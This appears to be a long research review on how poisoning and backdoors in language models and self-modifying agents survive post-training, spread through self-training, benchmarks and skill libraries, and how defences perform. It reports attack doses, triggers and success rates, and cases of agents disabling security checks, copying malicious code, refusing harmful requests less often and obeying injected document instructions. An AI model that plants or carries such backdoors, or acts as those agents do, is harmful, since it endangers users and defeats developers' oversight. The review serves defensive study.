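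In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues studied poisoning after pretraining. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Altering 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. One clean stage of preference training then reduced its success rate to nearly zero. So did a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to produce answers that a separate "reward model" scored highly. Both stages used data about harmlessness, so they trained the models directly against the backdoor's behavior.

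Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean stage had deactivated the backdoor without removing it. Their best evidence comes from runs in which they also poisoned the reward model, using the same trigger. Poisoning the reward model alone had almost no effect, but in the larger models it produced a strong backdoor when the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. However, the poisoned reward stage replaced the clean one in these runs, so they don't test what a clean stage does to the backdoor. In another experiment, a clean preference stage came between the two poisoned stages, and the later poisoning failed to revive the backdoor. A clean stage may therefore do more than deactivate a backdoor, at least if it comes before any further poisoning.

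### Post-training that never touches the poison

A backdoor is more likely to survive later training if nothing in that training contradicts it. In the 2024 experiments, the gibberish backdoor survived both stages of post-training and worked on up to 100% of prompts. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions also persisted. Ordinary chat data contains neither trigger, so training on it does little to remove the responses.

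The gibberish result is also the closest available evidence on small doses. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that the backdoor survived post-training when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, but no longer clearly survived at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, those doses are about a million tokens and 100,000 tokens. The larger dose is not much more than twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so a gibberish backdoor of roughly that size might well survive post-training.

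Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a far more dangerous behaviour can persist. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to work as agents that type commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. The poison taught the models to respond to a certain kind of file path with a command that downloads and runs the attacker's code. Each model then went through three clean training stages: worked examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward.

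At the end, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures matter if an attacker needs only one success, but they make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. On a single try, the largest agent produced the command about 51% of the time, the middle one 11% and the smallest less than 1%. Results also varied a lot between repeated runs, with the middle agent's 32-try figure ranging from 24% to 84%.

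None of the three clean stages did much to weaken the backdoor in the largest model. The attack's success rate was 92.0% after the worked examples, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The first clean stage actually made the backdoor more effective. Straight after pretraining, the average success rate had been only 30%, because the model could not yet act as an agent. Once it learned to use commands, it could also use the one the attacker had planted. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and after post-training they never produced the malicious command on a set of ordinary command-line requests.

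The form of the poison mattered as much as anything the developer did later. With the same share of poison and the same model size, the success rate was 92.7% when the poison stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, but 3.2% when it consisted of sample conversations demonstrating the behaviour. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean conversations overwrite a pattern of response fairly easily but don't overwrite what the model has absorbed as fact. Their result therefore applies to one well-designed poison, and many other attempts would probably fail.

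Backdoors from fine-tuning can persist too, despite the near-zero results of Sanderson and colleagues. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), after clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a backdoor in coding agents still worked in 44% of triggered tests on a 7-billion-parameter model and 55% on a 3-billion-parameter one. The clean fine-tuning data consisted of solved software tasks, which don't necessarily conflict with the backdoor the way safety data does.

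### Planted preferences tend to fade

A planted opinion needs no trigger and affects every question on its subject, so post-training has more chances to disturb it. Graf and colleagues tested this with comment-style texts that favoured one company over a rival, taken from their study of web pages. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% poison, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. For each rivalry, they tested the models on 20 comparisons that had not appeared in the poison.

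At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, every model shifted by about the same amount before fine-tuning. The rate at which the 65-million-parameter model selected the attacker's preferred option rose from 55.3% to 73.9%, a shift of 18.6 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 19.0 points. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points (about 40% of the shift) remained in the smaller model and 2.6 points (about 14%) in the larger one. Less than one point remained in a 709-million-parameter model. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a conversation, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

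Before fine-tuning, the results at the lowest share of poisoned data, 0.001%, fit the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters. The shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, whose corpus was 20 times the size and so contained 20 times as much poison. Model size could also explain the increase, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues had found that planted preferences and false facts still had a measurable effect after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. This only partly conflicts with Graf and colleagues' findings, because a shift of two or three points may also count as measurable. But the two studies give different impressions of how well larger models retain a planted opinion. This may be because they used different post-training data, though neither study tested that.

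Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping the backdoor much better. Both trends could be real, because the two behaviours are quite different. A larger model may be better at storing a specific rule about a rare situation that later training never covers. It may also be better at adopting the balanced tone of its fine-tuning data whenever a user asks it to compare two companies. If so, hidden backdoors would become a bigger problem as models grow, while crude propaganda would become a smaller one. But the largest model in either study had only 4 billion parameters, so both trends could change well before frontier scale.

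### The persistent backdoor needed far more poison

Hu and colleagues tested 250 poisoned documents in five runs across the three model sizes, and the finished agent never produced the malicious command. The two most striking results therefore don't together show that 250 web pages can make an agent run an attacker's code. The table shows a selection of their results after all three stages of post-training. Rows with 50,000 documents or fewer are single runs, and the rest are averages of three. The "rare string" is a second trigger they tried, a sequence of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it.

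| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Model size | Trigger | Prompts with a hit in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00005% | 4B | File path | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.001% | 1.7B | File path | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 4B | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 4B | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.025% | 1.7B | Rare string | 20.8% |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 4B | Rare string | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 4B | File path | 92.7% |

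The 92.7% result took about 2,000 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. These documents were shorter, at around 200 tokens each, but they still added up to about 240 times as many tokens. Matching the two studies by tokens doesn't support the combined claim either. In the study with the 92.7% result, 2,500 documents come to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, and the best result with that many documents was 1.4%.

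The low-dose runs are too few to show where the threshold lies. The smaller model did far better than the larger one with 50,000 documents, which goes against the trend at 0.1%. Chance may explain this, or the smaller corpus may have helped. Nobody has run the file-path trigger on the 4-billion-parameter model at any dose between 250 and about 500,000 documents, so the number needed for a reliable attack could be anywhere in that range.

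To plant half a million documents by comment spam, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages and post some 13 million comments, given the 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated. A state with its own network of sites could publish that much text more easily, but the text would be concentrated on domains that a developer can block.

### Poison that arrives late

Poison in the pretraining data has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. The attacker also has to plant it without knowing what the later training will contain, which is one reason Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". Poison that enters during the last stage of training doesn't have to survive any further training, and judging by the fine-tuning experiments, it also needs fewer examples. Short loops are more exposed in this respect, because a loop that updates an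 existing model every few hours is doing post-training each time, and whatever it collected from the web may be the last thing the model learns before release.

A developer could respond by ending every round with a stage of training on trusted data. This need not slow the loop much. For the 4-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues, pretraining took four and a half days on 16 chips, while preference training took 25 minutes on eight, or about 0.2% as much computing time. But their backdoor still worked on 91% of prompts after the preference training, because the preference data was unrelated to it.

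## What happens to poison when a model trains on its own output

A backdoor that survives training can still disappear if the next model learns from text the backdoored model wrote, because it reaches that text only if something triggers it while the backdoored model is writing.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how often a poisoned model's answers to ordinary prompts contain the planted content. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, and then gave it prompts from public datasets. They tried five published backdoor methods with three goals each, and 13 of the 15 backdoors worked at least 84% of the time when the trigger was present. But the planted content almost never appeared in answers to ordinary prompts. The paper's text puts the share of such answers below 0.1%, although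 its tables include figures of up to 0.45% for backdoors and 1.1% for one planted false fact.

This is because ordinary prompts rarely involve the poisoned topics. Liang and colleagues searched more than 4.3 million prompts from datasets that developers use to generate training data, and at most 0.24% of the prompts in any dataset related to those topics. A model with a planted opinion about a politician is unlikely to express it when asked for help with algebra. The researchers argue that poisoning even 40% of the first model's data would not change this, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts.

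Research on distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's output, points to the same conclusion. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors mostly did not pass to students, probably because the triggers were so rare in the distillation data. Backdoors did pass when the attacker could anticipate what kind of data the developer would use. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), the distillation data contained triggers, and the students picked up the backdoor. But comparison models trained on the same data without a teacher learned it almost as well, so most of the effect came from the data. For a self-training loop, the source of the prompts may therefore matter more than whether the current model has a backdoor. A trigger is unlikely to appear in a fixed list of trusted prompts but could appear in prompts collected from the web.

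### Poison designed to spread

Liang and colleagues also built a poison meant to get around this obstacle. They placed the planted content inside ordinary answers on unrelated subjects, so the model learned to insert it almost anywhere. The poisoned share of the training examples was still 2%, but between 22% and 67% of the model's new answers contained the backdoor content. For planted opinions and false facts, the figure ranged from under 1% to 88%, depending on how the researchers embedded the text. Models trained on these answers were about as badly poisoned as the first one.

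The process then ran for five generations, with each model trained on the previous one's answers. The success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first generation, while that of the spreading version held steady or, in some cases, rose.

Adapting backdoors to spread made several of them less reliable in the first model, where their success rate fell from nearly 100% to 40–60%, though mixing the two kinds of poison half and half mostly fixed this. The poison is also easy to notice. If 60% of a model's answers contain the same irrelevant remark, a person who reads ten of them at random will almost certainly see it. An automatic check for sudden jumps in the improbability of the text caught 87% of the crudest version and 29% of a better-disguised one, but it also wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples. A search for phrases that recur across many unrelated answers would probably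 do better. The experiment also assumed that the attacker could edit a fine-tuning set directly.

### What rewriting removes

When developers have a model rewrite web pages, the planted text is in the model's input, so the model can repeat it without having learned anything from it. Graf and colleagues tested this with documents that had already passed the quality filters. For each of four kinds of poison, they planted examples in roughly 250 to 310 documents and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

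| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Preceding text repeated after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

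The gibberish attack worked with 250 documents, but an attacker would need to get about 21,000 into the corpus for 250 to survive a rewrite like this one. The harmful answers mostly survived but lost their triggers, so they could no longer teach a backdoor. They might still make a model more willing to give harmful answers in general, but safety training works against that.

Plain claims survived rewriting best, but clean fine-tuning nearly erased them in the larger models of the same study. So none of the four kinds of poison did well against both rewriting and post-training. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor could be an exception, since they planted it in ordinary prose and it survived post-training. Nobody seems to have tested that text against rewriting, but a model asked to paraphrase a factual-looking statement about file paths may well keep the statement.

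Graf and colleagues ran a single pass with an unpoisoned model, which kept 65.3% of the claims. If each later pass kept the same share, about 12% would remain after five passes in total. The true figure would probably be higher, because a claim already in encyclopedic prose is less likely to be lost when it is rewritten again.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, someone could in principle find the poison by reading the data. This isn't true of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They then ask it to do something unrelated, such as continue a list of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the answers. When asked for its favourite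 animal, the student says "cat" more often than before, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any task moves the student's weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's had moved. The effect did not appear in their experiments with unrelated models, which fits this account.

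The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. Afterwards, it did so in 50% when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training examples, but in only 13% without them. The effect's strength also depended on a setting of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

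Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did produce the effect while training all the weights, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, which contradicts the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared starting weights are required. But the effect was usually much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students exceeded everyone in the comparison group, and their typical gain was 0.8 points.

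Researchers also disagree about whether scrambling the data removes the signal. In earlier work, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing text largely destroyed it. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. After this change, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

A self-training loop usually offers the most favourable conditions for passing on poison, because each model tends to descend from the one that wrote its training data. Some developers use a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed more consistently this way, and that models of the same origin had no clear advantage. They also cite studies in which preferences passed between model families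 through ordinary prose that had been filtered.

The traits in these experiments were mostly fondness for an animal, a tree or a colour, which are very different from backdoors. A preference may slightly alter everything a model writes, while a dormant backdoor may leave much less of a trace in ordinary output. The results of Liang and colleagues suggest that common backdoors don't spread much by this or any other route.

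### How poison could build up over rounds

A simple model helps to show what the carry-over rate does. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that each round brings in i new poisoned items from the web, and that a fraction r of the poisoned items in one round's training data reappears in the next. The number of poisoned items in round n is then

N(n) = i + r × N(n−1)

This approaches i/(1−r) if r is below 1 and grows without limit if r is 1 or more. The table gives the numbers for i = 100.

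| Carry-over rate r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 130 | 139 | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 160 | 196 | 231 | 248 | 250 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 100 | 210 | 331 | 611 | 1,594 | No limit |

The experiments of Liang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of r, assuming the synthetic dataset is as large as the original. Dividing the contaminated share of the answers by the original 2% gives a rate between 0 and about 0.23 for ordinary backdoors and 0.55 for the most persistent false fact. At those rates, most of the poison in any round is new, and nearly all of it soon disappears if the attacker stops publishing. For the spreading backdoors, r is between 11 and 33. That rate can't last beyond the first round, because poison that has gone from 2% of the data to 60% has almost no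 room left to grow.

Putting a measured r into the formula to see whether the total reaches 250 documents would be a mistake, mainly because r depends on whether the model has learned the poison at all. Suppose a loop takes in 100 gibberish documents a round, which was too few for Souly and colleagues' models. The model has then learned nothing it could reproduce, so r is zero and the total stays at 100. The units also don't match, because the 250 were pretraining documents, whereas Liang and colleagues counted fine-tuning answers that contained a planted statement. A rewritten copy that has lost its trigger doesn't count towards the 250.

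The formula also assumes that each round's data replaces the previous round's. Many loops add new data to the old instead. Poison then accumulates even if the model never reproduces it, so 100 new poisoned items a round add up to 300 by the third round. If every round adds a batch of the same size and the model reproduces poison in proportion to its share of all the data so far, the number of poisoned items eventually grows by about i/(1−r) per round, or 143 when i is 100 and r is 0.3. Their share of the data levels off because the clean data grows too. Keeping old data therefore helps an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, but not one who wants to make the model worse in general.

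The formula also omits poison in the weights. If each round continues training the same model, a backdoor can persist even when the new data contains no poison, as long as further training doesn't remove it.

### Model collapse needs no attacker

A loop can also go wrong because models copy their data poorly. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare things disappear first. If something makes up one in 1,000 items and a model writes 1,000 items for its successor, it has a 37% chance of not appearing, and the successor then has no way to learn it. Over many generations, the output becomes narrower and less like the original data, and each model adds its own errors to those of the last.

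Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The later models were worse at predicting real text. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation reduced this to a minor loss.

Press coverage of the paper often left out that last result, but later work has focused on it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared loops that replaced their data in each round with loops that added the new text to everything before it. They used language models with 9 to 125 million parameters and a dataset of simple children's stories. Each model was worse than the last when the data was replaced, but error stayed level or fell slightly when the data accumulated. They also proved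 that this difference arises in a simple linear model, where replacement adds the same amount of error every round, so the total grows steadily. When data accumulates, round n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error.

Accumulation doesn't always work. The error still rose slowly in an image model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that under standard statistical assumptions, a loop can avoid collapse even as its share of real data shrinks towards zero. They also proved that without some of those assumptions, a loop can collapse very quickly even if it keeps the original data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) similarly proved that any fixed share of real data is enough to avoid collapse in a simple bell-curve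 model, though a smaller share makes learning slower.

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test on useful models. It used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a billion tokens and continued its pretraining on them, and the test covered three ways of prompting the model. The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger one's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Selecting the text by how predictable it was didn't help. A billion tokens of well-chosen real text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's unchanged, so the training procedure itself didn't cause the drop.

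A loss of one or two points over three rounds is small, but it means the loop was making the model worse. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training works, it is because people designed the prompts, filters and checks well. The early gains of Yu and colleagues' mathematics model fit this view, since the model trained only on answers it had marked as correct.

A training loop that loses rare content should tend to lose rare poison too, which is one reason to expect ordinary backdoors to fade. The standard remedy for model collapse is to keep the old data and add fresh human text, but this also keeps the old poison and lets in more. A developer can avoid most of this problem by keeping a fixed set of real data from a trusted source, but that set contains no recent information.

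### When someone else chooses the data

Selection can make a tendency grow from round to round even if copying alone would not. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that, if models learn roughly as an ideal statistical reasoner would, repeated self-training steadily strengthens their initial biases. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested five rounds of preference training in which biased answers also tended to be the better ones. The bias grew quickly for the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and hardly at all in the fifth. By then the preference data contained fewer cases of a biased answer beating an unbiased one, but the quality of the answers was also improving more slowly.

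*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when someone deliberately corrupts the selection of training data. A company shows users several outputs from its model, the users pick the one they like best, and the next model trains only on the picks. Some of the users work for a rival and pick badly on purpose. They don't add any text of their own, since every training example comes from the company's model.

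If users choose from a large number of outputs, the share p(x) of outputs of type x changes in each round to

p(x) × [(1 − φ) × w(x)/W + φ × v(x)/V]

Here φ is the share of malicious users, w(x) is how strongly honest users favour type x, v(x) is how strongly malicious users favour it, and W and V are the averages of w and v over the model's current outputs. With no malicious users, types that honest users favour more than average become more common, and the model ends up producing what they favour most.

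In an invented example, a model gives good and bad answers equally often, honest users favour good ones three to one, and malicious users favour bad ones three to one. With no malicious users, good answers rise from 50% to 75% in one round. If 20% of users are malicious, good answers rise only to 65% in the first round, but continued selection still takes them towards 100%. If 40% are malicious, good answers level off at 70%, and if half are, they never improve. In this example, malicious users change where the loop ends up only if they make up more than a quarter of all users, but any number of them slows it down.

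Wei and Zhang prove a more general version. The model still improves if the malicious users' preferences agree on the whole with those of the honest users. If they are opposed, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the model may drift or go back and forth. Mixing in real data does not restore the guarantee, because it pulls the model back towards its starting point while the selected part of the training set still pushes it the wrong way.

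This attack requires accounts on the developer's service, so someone who only publishes web pages can't carry it out directly. It matters most for products that learn quickly from their users, like Cursor's coding model. A web-based loop would be vulnerable to a similar attack if it used votes, likes or links to decide which pages to keep, since outsiders can manipulate all three.

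## Poisoning agents that rewrite their own tools and code

A self-modifying agent can improve by rewriting the software around its model, so an attacker can target that software instead of the model's weights.

### Improvement without training

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that starts with a simple coding agent able to run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the starting agent, using the same underlying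 model. Its new features included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

These gains carried over to a newer model, with which the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the improved agent solved 59.5%. A flaw in the agent's code would presumably carry over too, so swapping in a clean model wouldn't remove it.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the design so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. In the main experiments, the agent did not control the benchmark or the rule for choosing which agents to build on.

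Other agents leave most of their code alone and build up a library of skills, which are reusable tools or written instructions. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) splits this process between a "solver", which attempts a batch of tasks with the current skills, and an "evolver", which revises the skills based on what happened. Some of these agents store a new skill without testing whether it improves their score.

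Outside material can reach these agents at several points. The benchmark determines which changes survive, and developers often use one that somebody else published. Skills can come from public libraries, and *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 98,380 such skills that found 157 deliberately malicious ones. Agents also read web pages and code repositories while they work, and some learn from their users' approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine had little of this exposure because it ran in a sandbox with limited network access, so an outsider's best way in would have been the benchmark.

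### A poisoned benchmark

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, so that it inserts a backdoor into one particular program and copies the alteration into every new compiler it builds. Anyone who then used it to rebuild the compiler from clean source code would still get a compromised one.

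Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether a self-modifying coding agent could pass on a flaw in a similar way in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. They wrote a benchmark of five tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a check on a web server's identity. Doing so can be legitimate on a private test server, but on the open internet it lets an attacker intercept the connection. They let three agents improve themselves on this benchmark, then gave them ten ordinary tasks, three times each, where the check should have stayed on.

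Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched the check off in all 30 solutions in both runs. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which rewrites its own instructions, did the same in three runs with two different models. Agents that had improved on a clean version of the benchmark never switched it off. The poisoned agents had written themselves a rule for passing the tests and applied it everywhere, including in larger programs where the web connection was incidental.

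The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack until the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which an outside attacker could not do. The original prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. The designers wrote it that way to keep the agent from overfitting to its benchmark, and it happened to hinder the attack too. Even with the changed prompt, the attack worked with only one of the three models tested.

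After poisoning the agents, Roesner and Kohno had them continue improving themselves on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to ordinary tasks still had the flaw.

| Benchmark used after poisoning | Darwin Gödel Machine (changed prompt) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
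| Benchmark designed to counter this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark didn't help because an agent could pass it with the check on or off, so removing the bad rule gave no advantage. Backdoors in weights survive unrelated post-training for much the same reason. The general security benchmark included a task on this flaw, but the task's wording did not reliably trigger the bad rule, so the agents often passed. Only the benchmark built with knowledge of the poison had much effect, and only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA narrowed its rule to cases that call for it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

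The experiment shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work. Every task in the benchmark pushed the agent towards the same flaw, and nobody has tested a few poisoned tasks hidden among hundreds of normal ones. Early on, the researchers tried several other flaws that did not look promising enough to pursue. They later got a second flaw into all three agents. It disables a check on digital signatures, but it appeared in only 15 of 48 solutions from SICA.

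### Skills that copy themselves

EVOMAL is an attack on skill libraries that anyone can contribute to. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only if the agent ran the malicious skill, but in EVOMAL the agent only has to read it, because agents often model new skills on existing ones. Wu and colleagues put harmful code inside ordinary-looking tools and surrounded it with material that made it seem a required part of any tool. An agent that imitated such a tool could then copy the harmful code into its own skill.

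Their measure, the agent self-poisoning rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent writes and stores a new skill that reproduces the planted pattern. They added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 programming tasks. The rate ranged from 20.3% to 41.8%, or 31 to 64 new malicious skills per model. In 78.4% of tasks, the five skills that the agent retrieved included at least one planted skill, and the models copied from it in 26–53% of those cases. Nearly all the copied code ran in a sandbox with fake passwords.

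The set-up favoured the attack. The agent had to write a reusable tool for every task and could read the retrieved skills but not use them directly, and the researchers had selected tasks that suited such tools. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most susceptible model, was 41.8% on the selected tasks and 25.8% on the full set of 500. The measure also counts some harmless copying. The highest rate in the study, 86.7%, came from 15 tasks that the planted skills had been tailored to, but the same test gave 46.7% with harmless skills.

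The researchers then ran five more rounds, replacing half the library each time, mostly with skills the agent had just written. In one version, they removed the planted skills after the first round, but the rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next still rose to 68% because the model kept copying its own infected skills. Gemma's rate rose to 29.4% and Devstral's held steady, while the infection died out or was fading in the other three models.

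Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a formula from the study of epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here q is the number of times an infected skill is retrieved per round, c is the chance that the agent copies it each time, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. Like the carry-over rate, ρ has a threshold at 1, above which the infection can sustain itself. If an infected skill is retrieved six times in a round, the agent copies it half the time and half the copies stay, ρ is 1.5. DeepSeek copied infected skills most readily, but its skills were so specific that it rarely retrieved them for later tasks. The researchers' estimate of ρ had wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would last, so the formula explains these outcomes better than it predicts them.

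Adding four lines to the agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all of this. The lines told the agent to distrust text that presents code as mandatory and to refuse to copy that code. The self-poisoning rate fell to 6.7% (one task out of 15) in the worst case and to 2.6% or less in all others, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The instruction also worked against several reworded and disguised versions of the attack. However, it is tailored to one style of poison, and DeepSeek had copied harmful code in 11.1% of tasks even when no persuasive text accompanied it.

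Existing scanners did much worse. One code scanner caught 85% of the infected skills the agents wrote, but only 7% after the researchers changed one line of the harmful code.

Other attacks may be harder for a defence to recognise. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes poisoning through experiences that really succeeded and passed verification, so a rule that keeps only successful work would not exclude them. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to poison a defence that writes new rules after each attack it observes. An attacker can make it store a rule that still blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. That would hold up the agent's work directly, whereas most of the other attacks here leave the agent working normally.

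### Drift without an attacker

Agents can also become less safe when nobody is trying to corrupt them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent build a memory of strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions had suddenly deteriorated.

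The same team gave agents pairs of similar tasks, such as unpacking two archives, to see whether they would write an unsafe tool for the first and reuse it on the second. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the 25 cases ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. Each case targeted a known type of security flaw, so the figure doesn't mean two-thirds of the tools agents write are unsafe.

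In one test that did involve an attacker, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time, which rose to 69.0% when it was prompted to assess safety first. Reminders helped less with drift. An agent told to treat its memories as reference material refused 66.9% of harmful requests, still far below the original 99.4%.

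Drift can also make a later attack easier. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files and messages and acts for its user. In the learning phase, a simulated user asked it to carry out the task described in a document, then thanked it. In the test phase, the user asked only for a report or summary, but a third party had added an instruction to the document. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent follows the added instruction.

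After agents learned from this feedback, the average attack success rate rose by 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points when they learned by writing skills, and by 3.0 to 39.3 points when reinforcement learning changed their weights. Writing skills from just 12 conversations raised one model's rate from 4.7% to 53.5%. Attack success increased in 23 of the 35 combinations of model and task.

Wang and colleagues traced the change to praise that rewarded the agent for carrying out the document's instructions without showing that they counted only because the user had asked. In one set of tests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 35.8% after the usual praise. Adding conversations in which the agent just read a harmless document left the rate at 35.0%. When the added documents contained instructions and the user praised the agent for not following them, the rate was 5.8%. Marking outside text as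 untrusted, a standard defence, cut the attack success rate from 95.0% to 37.5% for an agent that had learned by reinforcement learning, and from 97.5% to 47.5% for one that had learned skills.

The learning phase was short and artificial, and the study did not cover months of mixed use. Still, the result matters for loops that learn from the web, because an agent that has become more inclined to obey the pages it reads is more likely to act on a harmful suggestion in one, and a loop that trains on the agent's transcripts would then learn from that action.

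### Easier to attack, and easier to repair

An agent's skills are probably easier to poison than a model's weights when the agent uses material that anyone can supply. EVOMAL planted eight skills, but planting just one still gave a self-poisoning rate of 19.6% with DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor in an agent's weights took about half a million documents. The two attacks have different goals, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the skill attack also takes effect within a few tasks and doesn't have to survive pretraining and post-training. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework for agents that update themselves. All 40 persisted, and Hermes's security scanner blocked only one when the changes came through the agent's own updates.

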